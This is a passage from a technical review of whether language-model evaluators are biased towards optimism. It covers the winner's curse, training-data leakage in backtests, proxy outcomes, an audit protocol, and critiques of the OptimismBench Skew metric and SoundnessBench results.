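Subtracting this from r gives the expected signed error for a plan with that rating:

[τ²/(σ² + τ²)] × (r − μ).

The highest of the n ratings is expected to be μ + mₙ√(σ² + τ²), where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Substituting it for r gives

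expected disappointment = mₙ × τ²/√(σ² + τ²).

With ten plans, mₙ is about 1.54. If σ and τ are both 1 point, then on average the best-rated plan's rating is 2.18 points above the mean but its true value is only 1.09 points above it, a shortfall of 1.09 points. The shortfall grows to 1.77 points with 100 plans and 2.29 with 1,000. It should therefore be larger for an agent that generates many plans, even if its evaluator is no more biased. The curse also affects organisations that approve many plans. Under the same assumptions, the better-rated half of a large set falls short of its ratings by 0.56 points on average.

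When all plans are equally good, σ is zero and the apparent differences are all noise. Smith and Winkler's example has three such options and a noise standard deviation of 1, so the formula gives a disappointment of 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the curse. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their original paper reported 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

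To separate the winner's curse from optimism, the analyst has to compare ratings with outcomes for all the plans or a random sample of them. Suppose an evaluator adds b points to every rating. In the ten-plan example, on average, the top-rated plan then falls short of its rating by b + 1.09 points, while a randomly chosen plan falls short by only b. A team that executes only its top-rated plans cannot tell an unbiased evaluator with noisy ratings from a precise one that rates everything too highly.

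Before choosing a plan, a team that knows σ and τ can replace each rating with the expected true value given above. This correction, called shrinkage, moves each rating towards the mean, and halves its distance from the mean if σ and τ are equal. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta. Well-calibrated probabilities need no shrinkage because they already equal the success rates of the plans that receive them.

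Asking the evaluator twice is not enough to estimate τ. When Vivalt repeated her requests to GPT-6 Astra, its forecasts of treatment effects changed by only 0.011 standard deviations on average, but their average absolute error was 0.098. Some of this error came from sampling noise in the results, but a model can also misread a study in the same way every time, and repeating the request does not reveal that kind of error.

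### The evaluator may already know the result

Prospective forecasts are the safest test of an evaluator, because the results do not exist when it answers. They are also slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which they show a model an old plan and ask it to predict a result they already know. The model's training data may include that result, for example in a paper reporting the experiment or in news about the company.

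Such leakage usually makes forecasts look better than they are. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

Here w runs from 0, for no leakage, to 1, when the model repeats the result. Leakage multiplies the error by 1 − w, so if w is 0.5 for every plan, an evaluator that would be 25 points too optimistic without leakage has a signed error of 12.5 points. Its Brier score improves more, because halving each error cuts its square to a quarter.

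Leakage can also create apparent optimism if a model's training data reveals more successes than failures, perhaps because people write more about successes. Suppose 30 of 100 plans succeed and a well-calibrated evaluator gives each a 30% chance. If its training data reveals that 15 of the plans succeeded, and it raises those forecasts to 100%, its mean forecast rises to 40.5%. The evaluator now looks 10.5 points too optimistic, even though every forecast it changed became more accurate.

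To avoid testing a model on outcomes already in its training text, evaluators usually rely on its knowledge cut-off, the date at which that text is supposed to end. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cautions that developers publish these dates to inform users, not to guarantee that the text contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 replied that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cut-off, as long as nobody later adds news to its instructions.

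The date of the result needs equal care. Vivalt dated each economics paper by the first public release of its findings and tested each model only on papers released after its reported cut-off. That left 36 papers for GPT-5.5 but only 21 for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Researchers often present results before releasing a paper, so she also searched for talks, abstracts and press reports, and asked the models whether they recalled any findings. They recalled none from the papers she kept, but recalled some from papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures.

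Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cut-off is a poor test for leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cut-offs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after the cut-off than about later months. Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. One checks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cut-off, which points to leakage because accuracy should otherwise change gradually over time. The other uses a control model whose training data predates all the results. If the tested model's error rises more across its cut-off than the control's does over the same period, the difference estimates the leakage.

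A more direct check is to withhold the plan and ask for the result. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes such probes for central-bank statements, which give a model only a date and a question about what happened afterwards. For ventures, the prompt might give only the company's name and ask what happened to it. Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging the answers. If 70% of ventures fail, a model that always answers "failed" will be right 70% of the time without remembering anything.

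Masking means hiding names, dates and later information from the evaluator. It helps, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that hiding later information does not remove what the model learned in training, and a distinctive plan may be recognisable without its name. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work either.

Evaluators that search the web can find a plan's outcome even if their training text doesn't contain it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the search to pages from before that month. It returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize. Search engines can also leak information through their rankings. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave a prominent place to the city's virology institute,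 which became famous only during the pandemic. Using a fixed archive of dated documents avoids some of these problems, and turning search off avoids all of them.

### Execution and funding can change the outcome

A good plan can fail because somebody carried it out badly. Suppose ideas of a certain kind work 30% of the time when the test is coded correctly, but coding errors ruin a third of all tests. Only 20% of the tests then succeed, and an evaluator that gives each such idea a 30% chance seems 10 percentage points too optimistic. The evaluator is too optimistic only if the success criterion counts coding errors against the plan.

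An analyst can tell weak ideas from weak execution by recording the quality of the execution separately from the result. In a study of research ideas, Si and colleagues let the people testing the ideas change details such as datasets, but not the core method. Reviewers scored how faithfully each project followed its idea. Human ideas averaged 6.48 out of 10 and machine-written ones 6.42, and the code for both groups averaged 3.58 out of 5. Worse execution is therefore unlikely to explain why the machine-written ideas lost more points. Weak execution could still have lowered the results of both groups, since neither faithfulness score was close to 10.

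Removing failed executions from the data can introduce a new bias. Of the 66 people who joined the study by Si and colleagues, 23 did not finish. Twenty-two of them stopped for personal reasons, so their dropping out is little evidence about the ideas. The other person's idea was too vague to carry out. That is arguably a failure of the plan, so excluding it makes the people who had rated the idea look slightly less optimistic than they were.

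Circumstances outside the plan can also have large effects. In *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, Cao, Koning and Nanda studied a website for launching digital products where nine in ten users on a typical day are men. Products aimed at women that launched on such days grew 45% less over the following year than products aimed more at men. An evaluator that judged only the quality of these products would look too optimistic about the products for women.

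The evaluator's approval can also change the result. Valdrighi and colleagues describe predictions that alter what they predict, as when a high estimated risk of disease leads to early treatment that prevents it. A favourable rating of a plan often has the opposite effect, making the predicted success more likely by attracting money and staff. Suppose a venture has a 50% chance of success with funding and a 20% chance without it, and the evaluator forecasts 45%. That forecast is 5 points too low if the approval brings funding and 25 points too high if the money goes elsewhere.

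The forecast should state its conditions, for example "if the venture receives $1 million this year". The analyst then compares it only with the outcomes of ventures that received that amount, including some chosen at random. D'Amour points out that such comparisons also require the outcome to depend on the decision and not on how somebody reached it. This condition fails if managers work harder on projects that a trusted model has rated highly, so the people who carry out and judge the plans should not see the ratings.

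### Early results and substitutes for success

Successes and failures may take different amounts of time to appear, which can skew the success rate among cases settled so far. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives each of 100 ventures a 30% chance of reaching a revenue target within five years. After two years, 12 have reached it and 8 have closed. The success rate among these 20 settled cases is 60%, so the evaluator looks 30 points too pessimistic. Now suppose success means staying open for five years, again with a 30% chance. After two years, 40 ventures have closed and none can yet count as a success. The success rate among settled cases is 0%, so the same forecast looks 30 points too optimistic.

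Paleka and colleagues found early results of this kind in forecasting datasets. One set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have confirmed a "no" until 2036, so the question's presence in the set revealed that the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to include only questions whose answer would be known by the date of the analysis, whichever way they turned out. For ventures with a five-year target, this means waiting five years before including any of them, even those that fail in the first month.

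Waiting doesn't help if the analyst lists the plans afterwards. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Newspapers stop writing about it, so a researcher who uses later news to write questions is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, which was zero. Lists built from published papers or surviving companies omit failures in the same way. They raise the apparent success rate and can make an optimistic evaluator seem accurate.

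Some outcomes remain unknown even after a long wait. Statisticians can weight the known cases to represent the missing ones, but *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that this relies on assumptions linking the missing results to recorded information. Researchers may instead use a proxy, such as publication or citations. The error measured against a proxy has two parts:

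forecast − proxy = (forecast − outcome) + (outcome − proxy).

If 30% of projects succeed but only 10% lead to a paper at a leading conference, a well-calibrated evaluator looks 20 percentage points too optimistic when conference papers are used to measure success. An analyst can avoid this by asking the evaluator to forecast the chance of a conference paper instead. The analyst can also determine the true outcome for a random sample of plans and use it to estimate how much of the apparent optimism comes from counting papers rather than successes.

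*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used citations and conference acceptance to judge 200 research ideas from a language model. An idea scored well if it closely resembled an influential paper from the following 30 months, and it scored zero if it resembled none. Among the 100 ideas the model based on existing papers, those that a second model rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concluded that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

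An idea can score low on this proxy without being bad. An idea that nobody tried scores zero, just like one that failed, and an original idea is less likely to resemble what other researchers were already writing. Jiang acknowledges both problems. The scores also depend on how close a match has to be. At the chosen threshold, ideas based on existing papers scored 2.5 times as high on average as ideas written without them, but with a looser threshold the ratio fell to 1.1.

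Leakage may also have affected the comparison. The model that wrote the ideas had a cut-off of December 2023, but the "future" papers began in June 2023. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but they are an overlap, during which the model could have learned from papers it was supposed to anticipate.

### An audit protocol

An organisation that wants to know whether its evaluator is optimistic can avoid most of these problems by planning the audit before it makes any decisions:

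1. Write down what counts as success, by what date, and with what budget. If the criterion is a proxy, ask the evaluator to forecast that proxy.
2. Record a probability for every plan, including those the organisation will reject, before anyone starts work. Save the date, the prompt and the exact version of the model, and hide the forecasts from the people who will carry out and judge the plans.
3. Carry out the approved plans and a random sample of the rejected ones with the same resources. Record each plan's chance of selection and any problems with its execution.
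4. Wait until the deadline has passed for the whole group. Count plans that proved impossible to carry out according to the rule set in step 1.
5. Weight each result by one divided by the plan's chance of selection, and report the average signed error with a 95% interval. If several plans share a team or dataset, calculate the interval by resampling those sources.

Suppose an evaluator judges 400 plans. It gives each of the 100 approved plans a 60% chance of success and each of the 300 rejected plans a 30% chance, so its mean forecast is 37.5%. The organisation carries out all 100 approved plans, of which 40 succeed, and a random 100 of the rejected ones, of which 15 succeed. Each rejected plan in the sample counts as three, so the estimated base rate is (40 + 45)/400, or about 21%. The signed error is about +16 points, with a 95% interval from +10 to +22 if the plans are independent. Using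 only the approved plans would have given an error of +20 points.

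## Tests that need no outcome, and what they miss

An audit against outcomes can take years. Some tests give a result the same day because they check whether an evaluator's answers are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. For example, if a plan must either succeed or fail, the evaluator's probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%.

### The paired questions in OptimismBench

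Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench on this rule. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas such as business, public policy and health habits. In one, a clothing store owner is considering selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model estimates the chance that the online store becomes profitable. In a separate request with the same scenario, it estimates the chance that the online store does not.

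Each of 16 models answered every question five to ten times. Cho and Koshiyama then calculated a score they call Skew:

Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the answer about success and s⁻ is the answer about failure. A positive score is read as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, at −5.1 and −7.7. Each of the 16 results is unlikely to be due to chance.

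Another 15 questions stated the probability, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the Skew was zero. The models therefore deviate only when they have to estimate a probability themselves.

The scores are also stable. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models but only 1.5 between languages. Adding one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario moved estimates much more. The two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet, but neither model's Skew changed sign. Skew therefore measures a lasting property of a model, though that property may not be optimism.

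### What the formula measures

The meaning of the score depends on how Cho and Koshiyama coded s⁻, and an example in their appendix shows that it is the stated chance of failure. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. They calculate 72 − (100 − 20) = −8 and call the pair pessimistic. The Skew is therefore the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers doesn't change it. A model that gave the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of not passing would also score −8.

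The table shows four possible pairs of answers about a plan whose true chance of success is 50%. Subtracting the answer about failure from 100 gives the chance of success it implies. The last column is the average of the two implied chances of success, minus 50.

| Answers (success / failure) | Implied chances of success | Skew | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90 and 90 | 0 | +40 |
| 10 / 90 | 10 and 10 | 0 | −40 |
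| 50 / 70 | 50 and 30 | +20 | −10 |
| 70 / 15 | 70 and 85 | −15 | +27.5 |

The consistent optimist in the top row gets the same score as the consistent pessimist below it. The third evaluator is too pessimistic, but its score counts as optimistic. The last pair is the example in the OptimismBench abstract, where a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call that model optimistic, but its Skew is negative.

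A short calculation shows why this happens. If p is the true chance of success, the errors in the two answers are

e⁺ = s⁺ − p

e⁻ = s⁻ − (100 − p).

Their sum is s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, which is the Skew. Optimism makes the error about success positive and the error about failure negative, so it tends to cancel in the sum. Measuring it requires the difference:

optimism = (e⁺ − e⁻)/2 = (s⁺ + 100 − s⁻)/2 − p.

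The p cancels out of the Skew but not out of the optimism, which is why the Skew needs no outcome and optimism does. The two quantities also contribute separately to the total error:

average squared error of the two answers = optimism² + (Skew/2)².

For the evaluator that answers 50 and 70, this is 10² + 10² = 200. Replacing them with 40%, the average implied chance of success, and 60%, its complement, removes the part due to Skew, but the evaluator is still 10 points too pessimistic.

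A positive Skew is therefore evidence of acquiescence, or of some other incoherence that makes the two answers add up to too much. The two errors add up to the Skew, so at least one of them must be at least half as large. For GLM-4.7-flash, the average answer about success or the average answer about failure was at least 8.3 points too high, whatever the true chances were.

### The answers behind the scores

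Cho and Koshiyama report the average answers of six models in a smaller trial with five runs. The last column of this table is the average of the two implied chances of success.

| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Average implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
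| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 all rated failure as more likely than success, but they are among the 14 models classed as optimistic. Sonnet 4.6 is classed as pessimistic, even though its average implied chance of success is slightly higher than Haiku 4.5's and Pro 3.1's.

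All six models judged the same scenarios, so differences in the last column equal differences in their signed errors. The most and least favourable models are only 5 points apart in that column, although the six models' Skews range over almost 21 points. Some of the small differences in signed error may be noise.

The Skew still matters to anyone who asks only one of the two questions. When asked about success, GPT-5.4-mini was about 14 points more favourable than Sonnet 4.6. When asked about failure, it was about 7 points less favourable, with its answer implying a 44% chance of success and Sonnet's implying 51%. A company comparing the two models could reach opposite conclusions about which is more favourable, depending on which question it asked.

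Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge much of this. They describe Skew as a measure of internal coherence, note that their scenarios have no true outcomes, and advise readers to compare models and not to treat a score as the size of an error. They also split the score into two parts, which show how far each average answer is from 50. This is how they detected that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both.

That split does not support Cho and Koshiyama's headline, however. They define "classical optimism" as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, and pessimism as the reverse. By these definitions, none of the six models is classically optimistic, and Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 are pessimistic. The correct average also may not be 50. They call Sonnet's estimates of failure "near-accurate" because the estimates average 48.9, but that assumes about half of the scenarios would end badly, which nobody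 can check. The same doubt applies to their comparison of models before and after post-training and to their test of a prompt that warns against optimism, because both rely on Skew.

### Recommendations and salience

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other questions. The first was how strongly the model recommended a course of action and, separately, the alternative, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). Six models scored between −13.2 and −69.6, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. The second was how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario seemed (salience). All seven models scored between +16.2 and +42.3.

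The formula does not show either part of Cho and Koshiyama's conclusion that models are cautious when recommending but focus on opportunities when judging salience. Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 means its two recommendations added up to about 30, or 15 each on average. The model mostly advised against both the action and the alternative, which is not the same as preferring the cautious option.

Qwen3-Next-80B scored +42.3 for salience, so its ratings of opportunities and risks averaged about 71. These ratings are consistent, because a plan can have both large opportunities and large risks, and the ratings don't need to add up to 100. It is also unclear which salience question the models answered, because the main text describes ratings from 0 to 100, but the appendix prompt asks for the three most important factors and whether each favours a good or bad outcome.

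### How people answer complementary questions

Psychologists have long compared people's estimates for an event and its opposite. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If S(A) is the support for description A, and B describes the alternative, then

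judged probability of A = S(A)/[S(A) + S(B)].

Suppose the support for a venture's success is 6 and the support for its failure is 4, so the judged chances are 60% and 40%. Describing failure as "it runs out of money, loses its founder or fails for some other reason" instead of "the venture fails" brings more evidence to mind. If this raises the support for failure to 6, the judged chance of success drops to 50%, although nothing about the venture has changed. Both pairs of answers add up to 100%, so a paired-question test would not detect the difference.

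People can give inconsistent probabilities when they judge the parts of an event separately. In one experiment, people put the chance that an American death was due to cancer at 18%, to a heart attack at 22% and to other natural causes at 33%. These add up to 73%, but another group put the chance of death from any natural cause at 58%.

People do better when there are only two possibilities. Tversky and Koehler predicted in *Support Theory* that the two probability judgements would generally add up to 100%, and their evidence supported this. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) adds that the sums vary from person to person and case to case but average 100%, and explains this by random noise in recall.

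Another explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, gives the same result. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe it as a model in which people imagine N cases and combine what they see with a prior expectation centred on 50%. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

[N/(N + 2β)] × θ + β/(N + 2β).

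With N = 10 and β = 2.5, a 90% chance of success becomes 77% and a 10% chance of failure becomes 23%. Both move towards 50% but still add up to 100%.

If people judge plans this way, their average Skew should be close to zero, even though psychologists have often found people to be optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama leave a comparison with people for future work. Until someone makes it, the positive scores of language models are weak evidence that the models share the human bias.

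### Consistency checks for forecasters

Earlier tests of language models mostly ignored the direction of the inconsistency. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested models on claims and their negations. In 59 of 100 pairs, GPT-4o's two probabilities added up to more than 10 points above or below 100%. Random variation alone can produce such misses. Cho and Koshiyama's signed average improves on this because random errors cancel and a consistent bias in one direction remains.

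Other checks use different logical relations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which.

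Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules. One is useful for plans with several steps: the chance that a venture gets funding, multiplied by its chance of success if funded, must equal the chance that both happen. To compare violations of different rules, they treated forecasts as betting prices and calculated the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, this is

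−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total 10 points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because mistakes near 0% or 100% cost a bettor more. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles. Swapping the two forecasts does not change the score, so this measure cannot show optimism either.

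Consistency is an uncertain guide even to accuracy. On the website questions, models that violated the negation rule more tended to have worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.60), but on the news questions they tended to have better ones (−0.36). Violations of the rule about conditional chances tracked Brier scores more closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, but these figures come from a small set of models, and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check without knowing anything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Accurate probabilities must be consistent, but as Zhu and Griffiths point out, consistent probabilities can still be wrong, as when someone gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails.

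Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on questions with known correct probabilities. In one, three newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. A model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate requests, it estimates the chance that one of the papers is careful, and the chance of closure if the paper is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy

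0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

so a consistent model's direct answer must equal the weighted average of its other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own weighted averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average.

On simpler checks, including whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, every model's median deviation was at most 2 points. Newer models might therefore have smaller Skews than those in OptimismBench. The comparison is loose, though, because Potash's questions, unlike the OptimismBench scenarios, supply records from which a model can work out an answer.

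Because the correct probabilities were known, Potash could also check which answer was more accurate when a model contradicted itself. The weighted average was closer to the truth in 64% of the most inconsistent cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5, so there is no general rule for which answer to trust.

Inconsistency is still a useful warning before outcomes arrive. Depending on the model, the average error of direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large in the most inconsistent cases as in the most consistent ones. Part of this link is automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. An operator can use large contradictions to choose which plans a person should review, but plans without contradictions may still have poor estimates. Even in its most consistent cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers had an average error equivalent to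 about 6 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

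## Judging research proposals before the experiments

Experiments eventually show whether a research idea worked, so proposals should be a good place to look for optimism. But few studies of language models have used experimental results to do this. Some compare models' verdicts with reviewers' opinions, and others compare models' ratings with later publications. The studies that use experimental results mostly have models predict only which of two ideas will do better.

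### How Ho and colleagues built SoundnessBench

Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether models can recognise a proposed experiment that would not properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and has reviewers score each paper separately for soundness. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores. They labelled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more "high" and those with 2 or less "low", and dropped the rest.

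Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, with instructions to leave out the results and stay close to the original wording. To catch invented details, the researchers split each extract into individual claims, had another model check them against the paper, and discarded any extract with fewer than 70% of its claims supported. This left 641 proposals labelled high and 458 labelled low. One low-labelled proposal, with an average score of 1.0, was to use the absolute value function inside a neural network and test it on images of handwritten digits.

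Under the standard prompt, a model had to label each proposal "low" or "high", with no middle category. "Low" meant a weak contribution, for example one with a vague hypothesis, missing baselines or fundamental flaws, and "high" meant a strong contribution with rigorous experiments. The prompt contained no information about how many proposals deserved each label or how serious each kind of mistake would be, so it gave a model no basis for setting its approval threshold.

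### Threshold and discrimination

Under the standard prompt, nine of the 12 models approved more than 70% of the low-soundness proposals, and Llama 3.3-70B approved 98.0%. The strict prompt cut the average approval rate from 74.0% to 19.9% for low-soundness proposals and from 91.8% to 36.2% for high-soundness ones. As calculated earlier, the criterion c moved from −1.02 to +0.60, a shift from favoring approval to favoring rejection, and d′ fell from 0.75 to 0.49, which means the models became worse at distinguishing the two groups.

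Those values come from approval rates averaged over models, and individual models can behave differently. Calculating d′ separately for each model gives an average of 0.86 under the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini approved almost nothing under the strict prompt, so their d′ cannot be estimated there. Among the other ten models, average d′ fell from 0.85 under the standard prompt to 0.64 under the strict one, so the strict prompt did not make the models better at finding flaws. Part of this fall could be an artefact, because d′ stays constant as the threshold moves only if a model's assessments of soundness vary as much among sound proposals as among unsound ones.

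With the strict prompt, models also rejected good work. On average, they rejected 61.3% of the proposals from papers that ICLR had selected for a talk or a similar distinction, close to the 63.8% they rejected among all high-soundness proposals. One possible reason is that the prompt included an instruction to prefer "low" when information was incomplete, and a short extract from a paper is always incomplete.

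The two prompts affected GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 very differently. The table includes macro F1, the study's main summary score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each label's F1 score combines the share of proposals with that label that the model correctly identified and the share of proposals the model gave that label that actually had it.

| Model and prompt | Low approved | High approved | All approved | d′ | c | Macro F1 |
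|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 58% | 1.04 | −0.14 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% | 87% | 1.33 | −1.24 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 50% | 1.01 | +0.08 | 69.1% |

GPT-5.4 has the best macro F1 of the 12 models under the standard prompt, but Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher d′. Opus had a lower macro F1 because its threshold was so low that it approved 87% of proposals. The strict prompt corrected this and brought its macro F1 almost level with GPT-5.4's. The same prompt made GPT-5.4 useless as a filter, so a prompt that works well for one model may not suit another.

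GPT-5.4 was not lenient on average under the standard prompt. It approved about 640 proposals, and reviewers labeled 641 as sound. The totals were close because its 162 false approvals were offset by 163 false rejections, but it still approved 35.4% of the low-soundness proposals. Any evaluator that can't perfectly distinguish good proposals from bad ones will approve some bad ones unless it rejects everything, so a high false-positive rate is not enough to show leniency.

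A large part of the problem is that the models discriminate poorly between high-soundness and low-soundness proposals. Ho and colleagues tested a rule that ignores content and approves every proposal longer than the midpoint between the two groups' average lengths. It approved 63.3% of the high-soundness proposals and 41.5% of the low-soundness ones, which gives a d′ of 0.55. The average model's d′ was not much better, at 0.86.

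Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 35-billion-parameter model approved more low-soundness proposals than the 2-billion-parameter model (80.8% compared with 69.0%). Ho and colleagues conclude that larger models become more optimistic. The larger model also approved many more high-soundness proposals (92.8% compared with 71.8%), so although it was more lenient, it was much better at distinguishing the two groups, with a d′ of 0.59 compared with 0.08.

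### Lenient models or strict raters?

The labels in SoundnessBench are reviewers' opinions, so disagreement with them can show at most that a model is lenient. The reviewers had also read the full papers, so a low score might reflect disappointing results or careless execution that the extracted proposal doesn't show. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

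The number of proposals these experts rejected can be worked out from the scores of GPT-5.4, which rejected all 327 under the strict prompt. If a share p of the proposals is unsound, an evaluator that rejects everything finds all the unsound ones and is right in a share p of its rejections. Its F1 is then 2p/(1 + p) for the label "low" and 0 for the label "high", so

macro F1 = p/(1 + p).

GPT-5.4's macro F1 was 42.4% against the experts' judgements, so p is about 74%, or 241 proposals. Against the reviewers' labels, its macro F1 was 38.9%, so p is about 64%, or 208 proposals. No other whole numbers of proposals give these scores after rounding. The rest of the table comes from the results for the proposals on which experts and reviewers agreed.

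| | Experts: sound | Experts: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: high | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Reviewers: low | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| Total | 86 | 241 | 327 |

The experts were stricter than the reviewers. They rejected 42% of the proposals that the reviewers had rated highly and accepted 8% of those the reviewers had rated poorly. The experts judged 26% of the 327 proposals sound and the reviewers 36%, while the models approved about 72% on average under the standard prompt.

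Strict raters are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the reviewers were right about all 119 proposals they rated highly, they would have to be wrong about 116 of the 208 they rated poorly, more than half, for 72% of the proposals to be sound. The experts would have to be wrong about even more of their rejections. When both groups considered a proposal unsound, the models still approved it 63% of the time. However, both groups might be too strict in the same way, and comparing their opinions cannot reveal that.

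The experts' figure also cannot be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. By the reviewers' labels, 58% of all 1,099 proposals are sound, but only 36% of the 327 the experts judged are, a difference far too large for a random sample. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study could not measure how often two experts would agree.

The experts can also be scored as evaluators against the reviewers' labels. They approved 58% of the high-soundness proposals and 8% of the low-soundness ones, which gives a d′ of 1.59 and a c of +0.60. On the same proposals, the models' average approval rates under the standard prompt give a d′ of 0.58, and Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 1.33. The experts, who saw only the plan, were about as strict as the average model under the strict prompt, but agreed with the reviewers far more often about which proposals were weak.

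The choice of labels affects whether the strict prompt seems to help. The prompt raised the models' average macro F1 against the experts' judgements from 48.9% to 56.5%. But the average approval rates imply that d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.58, so the models did not discriminate better. Their scores rose because they now rejected most of the proposals, as the experts had.

These verdicts would not be forecasts of success even if the labels were perfect, because a sound experiment can show that an idea doesn't work and an unsound one can produce an impressive number. A model's high rating may also reflect a different standard from the reviewers' rather than an expectation that the experiment will go well. For example, one proposal claimed that a model trained on both audio and video would work efficiently with only one of them. GPT-5.4's assessment included the lack of any efficiency measure but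 still rated the proposal high, whereas the reviewers had complained about unfair comparisons and missing tests. Ho and colleagues suggest that models may use "high soundness" to mean only that a proposal has no fundamental flaw. They leave the link between these judgements and experimental results for future work.

### Literature searches and remembered papers

A model might approve flawed proposals because it doesn't know the relevant literature. To test this, Ho and colleagues used ScholarEval, an agent that searches for earlier work on each method in a proposal, scores the method's soundness from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. With an approval threshold of 5 or 6, the agent approved every proposal. With a threshold of 8, and counting only the 396 proposals for which it had scored at least 80% of the methods, it approved 73.3% of the high-soundness proposals and 65.7% of the low-soundness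 ones.

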